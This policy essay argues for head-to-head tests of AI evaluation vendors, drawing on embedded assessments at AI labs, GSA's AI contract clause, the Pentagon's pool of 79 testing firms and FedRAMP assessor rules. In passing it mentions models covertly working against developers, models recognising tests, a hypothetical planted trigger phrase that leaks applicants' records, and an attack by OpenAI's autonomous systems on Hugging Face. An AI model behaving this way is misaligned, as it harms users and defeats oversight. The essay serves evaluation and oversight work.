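# Using government purchasing power to compare AI evaluation vendors head to head

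## AI evaluation vendors and the government's power as a buyer

An AI evaluation vendor is a company or nonprofit that tests, audits or red-teams AI systems for others. Red-teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. Government agencies depend on these vendors when they buy AI systems the vendors have examined, and some agencies also hire vendors themselves. In both cases, the agency needs to know how far it can trust a vendor's report, but it currently has little information for judging that.

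Suppose an agency wants an AI assistant for its benefits caseworkers and asks two evaluators to examine the product. One reports eleven problems and the other reports none. The first may have raised many false alarms, or the second may have looked in the wrong places, run out of time or lacked the skill. The agency cannot tell which from the reports alone. If it had only the clean report, it would not even know there was a question, because a weak evaluator can produce a clean report on a flawed system. Economists call a service like this a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot easily judge its quality even after paying for it. An agency may learn that an evaluation was poor only when the system fails in use.

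One possible remedy is to test the evaluators by having each examine the same system under the same conditions, and to publish or at least record how much each finds. Few evaluators have an obvious reason to volunteer, but a government that spends heavily on AI might be able to require them to take part.

### What evaluators do, and for whom

AI evaluation vendors do roughly three kinds of work, and a single organisation may do all of them. Capability tests measure what a model can do, including unwanted abilities such as breaking into a computer network. Red-teamers look for inputs or situations that make a system misbehave. Audits of safety practices cover the developer as well as the model, including the developer's monitoring, internal tests, and written case that a model is safe enough to use.

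The nonprofit METR does a lot of auditing. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. That section set out the company's argument about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader, one-month assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR looked for misalignment risks, meaning the risk that an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer.

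The developer, the buyer of the AI system, or donors can pay for an evaluation. Who pays matters because of the risk of capture, in which an evaluator or overseer comes to serve the party it is meant to check. But an evaluator that refuses the developer's money still depends on the developer for access to the model.

The embedded assessors of late 2026 show how much evaluation depends on access. These outside evaluators work within an AI company and see some of what its staff see. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced employee-like access for six METR staff, whom it compared to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for the company's own pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz,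 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of each assignment. Two of the assessors published their terms separately, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Subject of the work at OpenAI | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
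| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; no payment |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, for monitoring and debugging training runs | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

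Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing, approves the individual staff members and decides whether to grant further access. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, though OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. In return, it may disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted version. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's arrangement, by contrast, resembled contract work for OpenAI, which is a fair description because OpenAI's own engineers are the first to read Goodfire's assessment.

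Several researchers objected that the pilot fell short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

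That reply is accurate, and it leaves the developer to write the terms. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had already published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors to work to, including time for the company to fix findings before anyone publishes them. There are decent reasons for a rule like that, since attackers could exploit a published weakness, but the company being assessed wrote it.

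The pilot is less useful than it may appear for an agency choosing between evaluators. Although four respected organisations will be working at the same company in overlapping months, they have different questions, access and amounts of time. If METR reported nine serious problems and Transluce two, that would not show which is the better evaluator.

### Comparing models and comparing evaluators

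In most published AI comparisons, one tester puts the same questions to several models and ranks the answers. METR's work at four developers was similar, with one evaluator and several companies. To compare evaluators, the organiser has to have several of them test the same AI system.

In a head-to-head comparison, several evaluators examine the same AI model or system, called the target, and receive scores for what they find. They work under common conditions, meaning the same access, time, computing budget and reporting rules. The computing budget matters because many attacks on AI models work by repetition, so an evaluator who can make a hundred thousand attempts will tend to find more than an equally skilled one who can make a thousand.

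To score evaluators, an organiser needs to know at least some of the flaws there are to find. One way is to use planted flaws, which the organiser puts into the target on purpose. Suppose an organiser plants twenty in the caseworkers' assistant. For one of them, it might train the assistant to reveal applicants' records whenever a message contains a certain phrase. Evaluator A finds fourteen and also reports three flaws that don't exist. Evaluator B finds six and raises no false alarms. The hit rate, the share of known flaws that an evaluator finds, is 70% for A and 30% for B. The organiser has to count false alarms too, since otherwise an evaluator could raise its hit rate by reporting everything it could think of. Someone must also check each report that matches no planted flaw, because some will be real flaws that nobody knew about.

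Hit rates change what a clean report is worth. Let $p$ be the chance, before any testing, that a system has a serious flaw, and $h$ the chance that the evaluator finds it if it is there. Leaving false alarms aside, the chance that a flaw remains after a clean report is

$$\frac{p(1-h)}{p(1-h) + (1-p)}$$

If half of all systems of this type have a serious flaw, the chance that this one does is 23% after a clean report from evaluator A and 41% after a clean report from B. An agency that sees the reports but not the evaluators' hit rates can't tell these cases apart, though it might reasonably buy the system at a 23% risk and refuse it at 41%.

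The figures are invented, and the step from the exercise to the formula assumes that an evaluator's record on planted flaws predicts its record on flaws in real systems. That assumption could easily be false. If planted flaws are easier to find, or different in kind, the comparison measures the wrong skill. Evaluators might then game the exercise by practising for it, raising their scores without getting better at finding real flaws. Much of the case for or against head-to-head comparison depends on how large the gap is between finding planted flaws and finding real ones.

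The government would also have to choose a target for the vendors to test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release misses some of the worst problems. Its main example is an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research says the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it. The essay adds that many risks depend on a company's controls and procedures as much as on the model, and that models may recognise when someone is testing them.

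Apollo Research has an interest in this argument because it sells or supplies the deeper kind of evaluation it recommends, but the argument seems right for dangers that arise inside an AI company. It is weaker for an agency that wants to know whether a product will leak applicants' records, because that agency cares about the finished system as configured for its staff. Comparing evaluators on finished systems could show which are good at finding that sort of fault, but it would show little about which could audit a training run.

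### Three ways to use purchasing power

The most direct way for a government to compare vendors is to buy evaluations itself, as the Pentagon has begun to do through a pool of 79 AI testing firms. As the client, the government can choose the target, set the conditions and pay several firms to do the same job, which is all that a head-to-head comparison requires. The drawback is cost, because each additional evaluator means another contract for work that partly repeats the last. The government also needs the right to hand the target over to the firms, and for a commercial AI model the developer has to grant that right.

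A government can instead refuse to buy an AI system unless a qualified evaluator has examined it. The much larger budget for AI itself gives sellers a reason to comply, and they pay for the evaluation. But if sellers choose the evaluator, those who want a contract will prefer one who finds little. How well the requirement guards against this depends on how the contract defines "qualified". A lenient evaluator with good paperwork can meet a standard based on staff numbers and written procedures, but risks failing one that requires a minimum score in a head-to-head comparison.

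The remaining option is to keep a list of approved evaluators and accept evidence only from them. FedRAMP, the federal programme for clearing cloud services, works with approved assessors this way. Entry to such lists usually depends on accreditation, a formal finding that an evaluator has the required staff and procedures, which need not measure how much the evaluator finds. The keeper of a list could also ask for a measured result. One comparison can then serve every agency that relies on the list, whereas direct purchase would call for a new one each time. However, a list can become difficult to change. Firms already on it have reason to favor entry rules that newcomers cannot meet, and the keeper may hesitate to remove a firm that dozens of agencies rely on. Some policy proposals would place auditors under an overseer for related reasons.

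These options combine easily. A rule that agencies may buy only examined systems more or less needs a list of evaluators, because contracting officers cannot be expected to judge evaluators on their own.

### What US federal measures do now

Three federal measures from 2026 concern the evaluation of AI that agencies use or might buy. Only one, the contract clause GSAR 552.239-7001, binds contractors. It comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing centrally for much of the federal government.

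GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), circulated in March, deals mostly with ownership and protection of government data, but one paragraph covers evaluation. Under that paragraph, the government could at any time run automated tests on the version of an AI system that its own staff use, and could choose the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) itself. The contractor would have to supply the necessary tools and interfaces. The government would own the benchmarks, test data and methods and would have no duty to reveal them. Letting the government withhold them is sensible, because a contractor who knows the questions can train a model to answer them.

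A revised draft in June exempted purchases in which a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, was only incidental to the main product. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, called this change an important concession to industry. The draft kept the government's right to test without warning. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the government would have to reveal its benchmarks only if it cited biased AI as grounds for action against a contractor.

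GSA then issued a final text as a class deviation, which lets it depart from its standing regulations before formal rulemaking. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported on 1 October that contracting officers could use the clause at once and that it would take effect on 19 October. Agencies keep the right to run automated tests on an LLM and decide what to test for, including safety, truthfulness, bias and "unsolicited ideological content". They may also stop using the LLM at any time. The duty to supply testing tools is weaker than in March. Contractors now owe only "best efforts", as Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. They must also make reasonable efforts to give the government access to a replacement model for 30 days before they withdraw a major version, or 15 days for a minor one.

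None of this compares evaluators, because in the March text the government tests the contractor's AI system. The text has no provision on who should run the assessments, how skilled they must be or how anyone would check their skill. Zava's account of the evaluation paragraph in the final clause describes the same arrangement. Evaluators would mostly fall outside the clause. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, the clause applies when the government is procuring an LLM or a product in which one is a material feature, and does not apply when a contractor uses an LLM only in its internal systems. An agency that pays for a red-team report is not ordinarily buying an LLM, even if the red team used LLMs to write the report.

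The clause could still help someone organise a comparison, because it addresses the problem of access. Under the March draft's licence to the government, officials and authorised contractors could use the AI system for any lawful government purpose. Wording like that could plausibly allow an agency to have three evaluators test the same deployed product. However, the right to test covers *automated* assessments. It is doubtful that this would include weeks of manual red-teaming, so an agency that wanted it would do better to write it into the order. Access is also weaker when an agency buys through a reseller and another company controls the model's retirement. According to Zava, the reseller must then pass on the retirement notice within five business days and make best efforts to obtain the successor.

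The drafts of the clause give some idea of how much a large buyer can demand. After more than 75 comments over the summer, GSA narrowed the clause to AI that the government is actually buying, capped contractors' liability for decommissioning costs and removed most of a contested set of "unbiased AI principles". The head of the Alliance for Digital Innovation warned that several remaining terms could keep technology companies out of the public market (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Sellers pushed back, but the government kept its rights to test their products and to stop using them, the terms closest to what a comparison of evaluators would need.

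In the same article, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Two competent evaluators might also disagree about its meaning, and so report different counts for the same system even if neither missed anything. A comparison that scored them on such a category would be measuring their politics.

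The clause does not appear to have changed since October. GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its standing catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. On 27 November, Zava still described the clause as a deviation, with formal rulemaking to follow. The rulemaking will include a public comment period, when anyone who wants the rule to cover evaluators can argue for it.

The second measure is a March 2026 agreement between GSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It supports USAi, a platform on which federal agencies try out and adopt AI systems. According to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026), CAISI will help develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in the work federal users actually do, along with guidelines for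 assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. GSA's release also lists help with choosing and interpreting benchmarks, and checklists for other agencies. This work should make agencies better at evaluating AI. Neither release mentions testing the outside firms that agencies might hire, although an agency with a sound method of its own would at least be better able to spot a bad report.

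NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, announced in late July, is the closest in design to a head-to-head comparison of evaluation vendors. NIST (2026) keeps test data in a closed environment that model developers cannot see into, runs every model on the same data with the same metrics, and plans to publish a leaderboard with measures of uncertainty. The programme is still small, having opened with results from one model and three image-analysis tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). NIST intends to expand it in four phases, eventually to hundreds of tasks.

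The programme's hidden answers, equal conditions and public scores are most of what a comparison of evaluators would require. But participants can join only as data providers, who submit a dataset and a task, or as model providers, who submit a model. Neither role would test an evaluation firm's ability to find flaws, because NIST does the measuring. NIST's *FAQs* also caution that a score on the present tasks may not carry over to new ones, and the same would be true of evaluators' scores.

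Participation is also voluntary. This works for models because their developers like to advertise a high rank. A weak evaluator gains nothing from a public hit rate and would presumably stay away unless its government contracts depended on having one.

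## The Pentagon's independent testers and its pool of 79 AI testing firms

The US Department of Defense buys more than any other federal agency, and in 2022 it gave 79 vendors places on a standing agreement to test AI. The department set the terms for applying and could have required a head-to-head comparison. It had decades of practice in keeping testers separate from the people whose work they test, and it had run well-known contests between rival aircraft.

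### How the military separates testers from programmes

A new weapon goes through two kinds of testing. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still working on the design. The programme office, the military team responsible for buying the weapon, usually runs it with the manufacturer to find faults early enough to fix them and to check the weapon against its specification. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops use the weapon in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. A radio might meet its specification in the laboratory and still fail operational testing because soldiers cannot work the controls in gloves.

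A programme office wants favourable test results because its budget depends on the weapon going into production. Each military service therefore gives operational testing to a separate agency outside the programme's chain of command. In 1983 Congress also created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a civilian whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. The Director reports to the Secretary of Defense, by law without needing any other official's approval, and sends Congress an annual report.

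The military services run most of the tests. The Director's staff approve the test plans for major programmes, observe the tests and write their own assessment of the results. A major weapon cannot go beyond a small first production run until the Director has reported whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary can still go ahead after a bad report, but does so knowing about the problems. In 1985, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, after operational tests showed little improvement over older weapons.

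The law also restricts whom the testers may hire. Employees of the company that makes a major weapon cannot help conduct the weapon's operational test, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. The Director cannot pay anyone who helped develop or produce a system for advice on testing it, unless the Director finds in writing that the adviser can be impartial.

These are strong protections against capture, but they do little to measure skill. A fully independent test agency can still miss a serious fault. The military does not ordinarily have two agencies test the same weapon separately and compare how many faults each one finds.

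The Director's office has also lost about half its staff. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 46, citing an internal review that had found redundant work and predicting savings of more than $300 million a year. Congress set the office's duties in law, so the remaining staff must still produce the same reports. The office oversees more than 200 programmes, so the workload rose from a little over two programmes per person to more than four. The office can respond by dropping programmes from its oversight list or by examining each one less closely, and either choice leaves more of the judgment to the services that want the weapons. Faults that nobody looks for won't appear in any report, and the military may discover them only years later, when the weapons are in use.

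### The YF-16 against the YF-17

In a fly-off, the military pays rival manufacturers to build prototypes and test-flies them before it chooses. The most famous one began in 1972, when five companies sent the Air Force proposals for a small, cheap fighter. The Air Force picked two companies based on their proposals. General Dynamics then built two YF-16s and Northrop built two YF-17s, each under a contract worth a little less than $40 million. Both companies worked from the same short list of goals, including a price of around $3 million per aircraft, and were otherwise free to design what they liked. General Dynamics used one engine of a type already flying in the Air Force's F-15, while Northrop used two smaller engines of a new design.

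The Air Force tested both aircraft in 1974 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. It measured the same things on each, such as acceleration, turning and range, and had several pilots fly both types. The prototypes flew against fighters the Air Force already had, rather than against each other, so that each faced similar opponents. Conditions weren't perfectly equal, because the YF-17 first flew in June, four months after its rival, and Northrop had less time to fix problems found in early flights.

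In January 1975 the Air Force chose the YF-16. The decision was easy because the aircraft manoeuvred better, especially near and above the speed of sound, and had a longer range. It would also cost less to buy and operate, partly because it shared an engine with the F-15.

Congress had told the Navy to base its own new fighter on the Air Force's competition. In May 1975 the Navy chose a design derived from the YF-17, which had lost that competition. The new design became the F/A-18. The Navy liked having a second engine for pilots far out at sea and thought this design would adapt better to aircraft carriers, and it was willing to pay more for those advantages.

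The two buyers looked at much the same evidence and reached different but reasonable decisions. Agencies choosing AI evaluators would probably differ too. An agency worried about a single disastrous flaw might want the evaluator with the highest hit rate and accept many false alarms, while an agency with only two engineers to check the findings might prefer a more cautious firm. A comparison would serve both agencies better if its published results included the separate measurements as well as an overall ranking.

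The analogy with aircraft is limited because a fly-off between evaluators would need planted flaws or some other source of known answers, whereas instruments can record how fast an aircraft turns without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. The defence and intelligence research agencies DARPA and IARPA have already run contests with known answers.

### How 79 vendors got their places

The Pentagon founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in 2018 to spread AI through the military. In February 2021, JAIC requested proposals for blanket purchase agreements, which set the general terms for future orders. These agreements guarantee vendors no work, and the government commits no money until an agency places an order.

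JAIC mainly wanted to make buying easier. According to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence*, it was moving from building AI products to helping the rest of the department adopt them. Jane Pinelis, its testing chief, hoped that a ready-made contract would help vendors cross the "valley of death" between development and use, where promising technology often runs out of money. A long list of vendors suits that purpose, and ranking them would have taken extra time.

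Edwards (2021) reported that JAIC expected to sign 15 to 25 agreements and to award them that July. In a September notice in SAM Daily's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021), the Army office handling the purchase postponed the awards to late November because it had so many proposals to evaluate. It later postponed them again, to December. The agreements began in late January 2022, and JAIC confirmed them on 10 February, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon’s AI center awards contracts to 79 companies*. JAIC ended up with at least three times as many vendors as it had planned for, but the Army's notices do not give the number of bidders, so it is hard to say how selective the process was.

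Of the 79 places, 44 went to small businesses and 35 to large ones. Sweetspot's *CDAO AI Test and Evaluation (T&E) Blanket Purchase Agreement* lists Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Ernst & Young and the AI data company Scale AI, along with dozens of firms little known outside federal contracting. IBM appears twice, so the list has 78 company names for the 79 places.

The firms also sell different things. The agreement covers building data sets, writing test harnesses (software that feeds inputs to a model and records the outputs), testing complete systems with their users, and managing projects. A company that assembles data sets has no hit rate to measure, so JAIC could not sensibly have put all 79 firms through one comparison. It could have compared the firms that offered to find faults.

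Some holders build AI systems or weapons that contain them, so they might one day test a product made by a competitor or by a company they hope to work for. The rules for orders mention a conflict of interest as a reason a vendor might give for declining to bid, which leaves much of the burden of disclosing conflicts on the vendor.

### What the firms competed on

The solicitation consisted of ordinary contracting documents. G2Xchange's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021) lists 14 attachments, several of which are versions of the same file. They include a questionnaire, a description of the work, a table of job categories, the department's ethical principles for AI, and the instructions and evaluation criteria, which the Army revised twice. Firms had about a month to respond, until 12 March 2021.

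JAIC very likely never compared the vendors on a common target before giving them places. None of the attachments' titles mentions a sample model, a test data set or a practical exercise, and the Army's notices about the delay refer to evaluating proposals but not to test results. This evidence is indirect, because the scoring rules themselves were in the criteria attachment. Still, having dozens of companies examine the same AI system would have required a target, a way to give everyone access and a deadline for findings, and there is no sign of any of these.

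The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took over the agreement after a reorganisation put JAIC under a new chief digital and AI officer. The CDAO's flyer *Test and Evaluation Services* offers agencies "vetted vendors" for independent testing. That description is fair if vetting means that officials read an application and found it satisfactory, but an agency could easily take it to mean that someone had checked how well the vendors test AI. An agency might similarly misread accreditation, which the Pentagon relies on for the assessors of its contractors' cybersecurity.

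JAIC promised that the agreement would establish evaluation criteria, performance metrics and standards, but these were for testing AI systems. A good standard for testing image-recognition software would help every vendor on the list, but would not help an agency choose among them.

### How an agency places an order

Suppose a Navy office wants someone to test software that identifies ships in photographs. It would follow the CDAO's *Test and Evaluation Services Blanket Purchase Agreement Ordering Guide* (2022). The office first describes the work, researches the market and makes its own cost estimate, which it keeps from the vendors. The CDAO then checks that the work falls within the agreement, and aims to answer agencies outside its own programmes in four to five business days.

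A contracting officer then sends the request to every vendor on the list. The guide recommends giving them ten calendar days to reply, or longer for complicated work. Each vendor sends a technical proposal and a price, or a "no bid" with a short reason. The Navy office's staff help rate the proposals, an official chooses the winner, and the contracting officer places the order. There is no fee for using the agreement, and the whole process takes under 90 days, according to the CDAO's flyer.

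The CDAO suggests that agencies judge proposals on factors such as the vendor's understanding of the task, technical approach, staff, areas of expertise, security clearances and past performance. Agencies must always consider price too. They may choose the cheapest acceptable proposal, or pay more for a better one after stating how much weight they give to quality. The Navy made the same kind of trade-off in 1975, but here the agency is judging the quality of a document.

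An agency can skip the competition in a few cases, such as when only one vendor can do the work to the required standard. That exception makes sense for a firm with the only suitable test range. It is harder to justify for red-teaming, because an agency that has never compared red teams has little basis for saying that only one is good enough.

A good past performance record doesn't show that an evaluator finds the flaws in the systems it tests. For orders of $1 million or more, the government writes an assessment of the contractor that later buyers can consult. It covers workmanship, costs, schedules and whether the contractor was cooperative and businesslike. An evaluator that delivered a clean report on time and under budget could do well on nearly all of this even if it had missed every flaw in the system, because the customer would have no way of knowing.

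The CDAO also encourages agencies to specify the results they want and leave the method to the vendor: "Don't inspect the process, just the outputs". This is good advice for many services, such as keeping a website running, where the agency can see whether the contractor has succeeded. But the output of an AI evaluation is a report whose quality the agency can't see, so checking how the evaluator worked may be one of the few safeguards left. Where no performance standards exist, the guide also allows an agency to ask the contractor to help develop them for future orders, so an evaluator could end up helping to write the standards for its own industry.

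The agency that places the order also pays for the work, provides staff to judge the proposals and rates the vendor afterwards. Nothing in the guide prevents that agency from being the programme office whose AI is under test. This is normal for developmental testing, and it is sensible for a programme to hire outsiders to find its faults early. But a vendor that embarrasses the programme might reasonably worry about its next order, whereas the Director's report goes to the Secretary and to Congress even if the programme office objects.

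### What agencies actually bought

The agreement has a lifetime ceiling of $249,548,124. The ordering guide limits each order to $15 million. On that reading, the ceiling would allow 16 orders of the maximum size, or many more small ones. News reports and JAIC's announcement described each vendor's agreement as worth up to $15 million, but 79 agreements of that size would total almost $1.2 billion, well over the ceiling.

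Agencies seem to have made little or no use of the agreement. HigherGov, a commercial database of federal contracts, records $0 in orders under the whole agreement (*Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) Test And Evaluation (T&E)*). It also shows none for two individual holders, Scale AI (*W52P1J22A0073*) and the consultancy BCMC (*W52P1J22A0016*).

HigherGov shows no orders under the testing agreement to any of the 79 vendors. This commercial database can be wrong. It gives the agreement's ceiling as $15 million in one place and $249 million in another, and it might miss orders that agencies filed under a different heading. But it does record about $12.7 million in orders to a single vendor under a sister agreement for preparing data for AI, which JAIC set up at around the same time. If the database includes those orders, it would probably include substantial orders for testing too.

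The Pentagon did buy AI testing during these years, apparently by other routes. In February 2024 the CDAO hired Scale AI for a year to develop ways of testing large language models for military use, including new sets of test questions (DefenseScoop, 2024). Scale AI was already on the agreement, but its record there shows no orders. In the same month HelloGov, which is not among the 79 firms, won an order worth up to $4.8 million to support AI assessment and assurance. The award notice, *AI Talent 2.0 BOA Assessment & Assurance SETA Support* (2024), lists the order under a separate agreement for AI talent. In November 2024 Kitware, which is also not among the 79, announced a $2.2 million contract to extend its tools for the CDAO's AI testing programme (Kitware, 2024).

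It is less clear why agencies passed over the pool. They may have found other contracts more convenient, or already had suppliers they trusted. The pool may also have saved them less work than JAIC had hoped, because it listed 79 firms with no evidence of what each did well. An officer using it still had to send a request to all 79 and read the responses.

The lack of orders also makes it harder for the agreement to improve over time as intended. The solicitation provided for adding and dropping vendors based on performance, according to HigherGov's summary, *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Test and Evaluation Blanket Purchase Agreement* (2021), but without orders there is no performance under the agreement to judge. The government also decided not to admit new vendors in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the agreement's official page, Tradewinds' *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Services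 Blanket Purchase Agreement (BPA)*. These limits have left little chance to update the vendor list, which dates from January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it does not include METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which have since specialised in testing large language models.

HigherGov's records for Scale AI and BCMC also show the end of the ordering period moving from January 2026 to January 2027. This was probably a correction rather than a one-year extension, because the solicitation offered a five-year ordering period, and in July 2022 the CDAO's guide already listed 26 January 2027 as the last day. As of early December 2026, agencies have about seven weeks left to place an order unless the government renews the agreement. The guide calls for a review in the final year to decide whether to renew.

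### Competing on proposals and competing on findings

A proposal describes work the vendor has not yet done. It can show officials whether the vendor understands the task and has people with the right clearances, but not how many flaws those people will find. Evaluators A and B from the earlier example found fourteen and six of the same twenty planted flaws, but both could describe the same methods, and B's proposal might well be better written. If A asks for $100,000 and B for $60,000, and officials rate the proposals as equal, B wins on price. The findings would have shown them that A costs about $7,100 for each planted flaw it finds and B costs $10,000.

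The vendors' marketing is not much help either. Noblis, one of the 79, promises in its *Test and Evaluation (T&E) Fact Sheet* (2023) to ensure that AI systems deliver "the right answer every time they are called into action". No evaluator can ensure that, and any of the other vendors could print the same promise. Noblis may well be very good, since it is a nonprofit with more than 25 years of testing experience and offers a tool for assessing how models withstand attacks and corrupted data. But the fact sheet gives no figures for how often the tool detects a weakness when one exists.

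A competition judged on written proposals also depends on how carefully the buyer reads them. In a lawsuit over a different Army contract, worth about $450 million, the losing bidder Trax alleges that the Army used AI to assess the bids and that the AI invented weaknesses in Trax's proposal. The Army has conceded that the record does not support one of the weaknesses it identified, according to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026). The rest is still an allegation, and the Government Accountability Office, which hears disputes over federal contracts, had earlier rejected Trax's protest. Human readers make mistakes too. Scoring vendors on their findings would still lead to disputes, but they would be about claims that can be tested. If an evaluator reports that a certain message makes a model reveal private records, someone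 can send the message and see what happens.

Choosing firms by what they find in a test also has weaknesses. A firm can do well in a single exercise by luck, especially if few flaws were planted, and one that is good at testing a chatbot may be poor at testing ship-recognition software. Examining a target takes much more labour than writing a proposal. The Air Force dealt with the cost by using both methods. It cut five companies to two on paper, then paid both to build something it could fly.

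An agency could do much the same under the existing agreement, because the ordering guide allows "other specific criteria" for an individual order. The Navy office could use written proposals to choose three vendors, then give each the same ship-recognition model, access and number of hours. In the original request, it would have to announce the exercise and how much it would count. The recommended ten days would allow only a small test, and the office would probably need to pay all three vendors for their time, as the Air Force paid both General Dynamics and Northrop.

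## FedRAMP's approved cloud security assessors

The Pentagon's agreement let 79 firms compete for work that apparently never came. Demand is steadier for the assessors approved by FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. A company that wants to sell cloud services (software and storage used over the internet) to federal agencies generally has to hire one of these assessors to examine its security. FedRAMP decides which firms qualify, but the cloud company picks the firm and pays it.

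The Obama administration created FedRAMP in 2011 so that one security review could serve every agency. Before then, according to the news organisation ProPublica, each agency vetted cloud services itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. The programme is part of GSA, which also wrote the AI contract clause.

AI products now go through FedRAMP too. The AI search company Perplexity recently became the first to complete the full version of a new, faster process at the most common security level, according to Will (2026) in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government hold certifications from the pilot phase. Nearly 100 more products have started the process, including some from Anthropic. These certifications cover the security of the cloud service, such as how the company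 encrypts data and controls access. An agency that wants to know whether a chatbot gives caseworkers correct answers still needs an AI evaluator.

### From the assessor's report to an agency's decision

FedRAMP replaced most of its older guidance in June 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that services now fall into four classes. Class A is an entry level, and B, C and D correspond to the old low, moderate and high levels. Companies can still use the older Rev5 process, but FedRAMP prefers the newer 20x process and will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications in June 2027.

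Suppose the company selling the caseworkers' assistant wants a Class B certification under 20x. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) describes how it would be assessed. The company documents its protections, then gathers evidence that they exist and that they work. If it relies on a firewall to block certain traffic, it shows the assessor the firewall's settings and evidence that the traffic is blocked, such as counts of what got through. The assessor has to examine the protections directly, reading the underlying code where appropriate, because documents and screenshots are not enough.

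The assessor then writes a summary of its findings on each security practice and an overall summary that includes any failures and disputes. It gives both to the company, which puts them in the package it submits to FedRAMP. The company may change the layout of the summaries but not their substance, and the assessor must check that the substance is unchanged. FedRAMP reviews the package, with the assessor available to explain its findings, and decides whether to certify the service. Each agency then decides for itself whether to use the service. The company must commission a new assessment at least once a year.

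When an agency sponsors an application under the older process, assessors usually still finish by recommending for or against the service. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* explains that they no longer make an overall recommendation when FedRAMP itself is the certifier. The change would help anyone who wanted to compare assessors, because two firms can recommend the same service for different reasons, whereas findings on each practice would show where they disagreed.

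It is somewhat unclear how far FedRAMP itself vouches for a service. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* acknowledges that current White House policy requires FedRAMP to assess a service's security before certifying it, though it may use assessors to help. But GSA told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough", only to give agencies enough information to decide. Agencies often lack the staff for a thorough review, so in practice they rely heavily on the assessor.

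### What the 2026 rules require of assessors

FedRAMP (2026) published its rules for assessors in June, and they took effect on 4 July. FedRAMP accepts assessments only from firms it has recognised, and a firm must meet several conditions to keep that recognition.

| Requirement | How often | If the firm falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditation by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) | At all times | FedRAMP withdraws recognition as soon as A2LA reports a lapse |
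| A favourable surveillance assessment by A2LA | Every year | The firm has 75 days to correct faults; after that, FedRAMP publicly marks it as "in remediation" and it must supply a corrective action plan |
| A favourable full reassessment by A2LA | At least every two years | The same |
| At least two assessments of Class B, C or D services | Every two years | FedRAMP warns the firm within six months of the deadline and asks for a plan; the firm loses recognition if FedRAMP rejects it |
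| FedRAMP's performance standards | At all times | FedRAMP can demand a corrective action plan |

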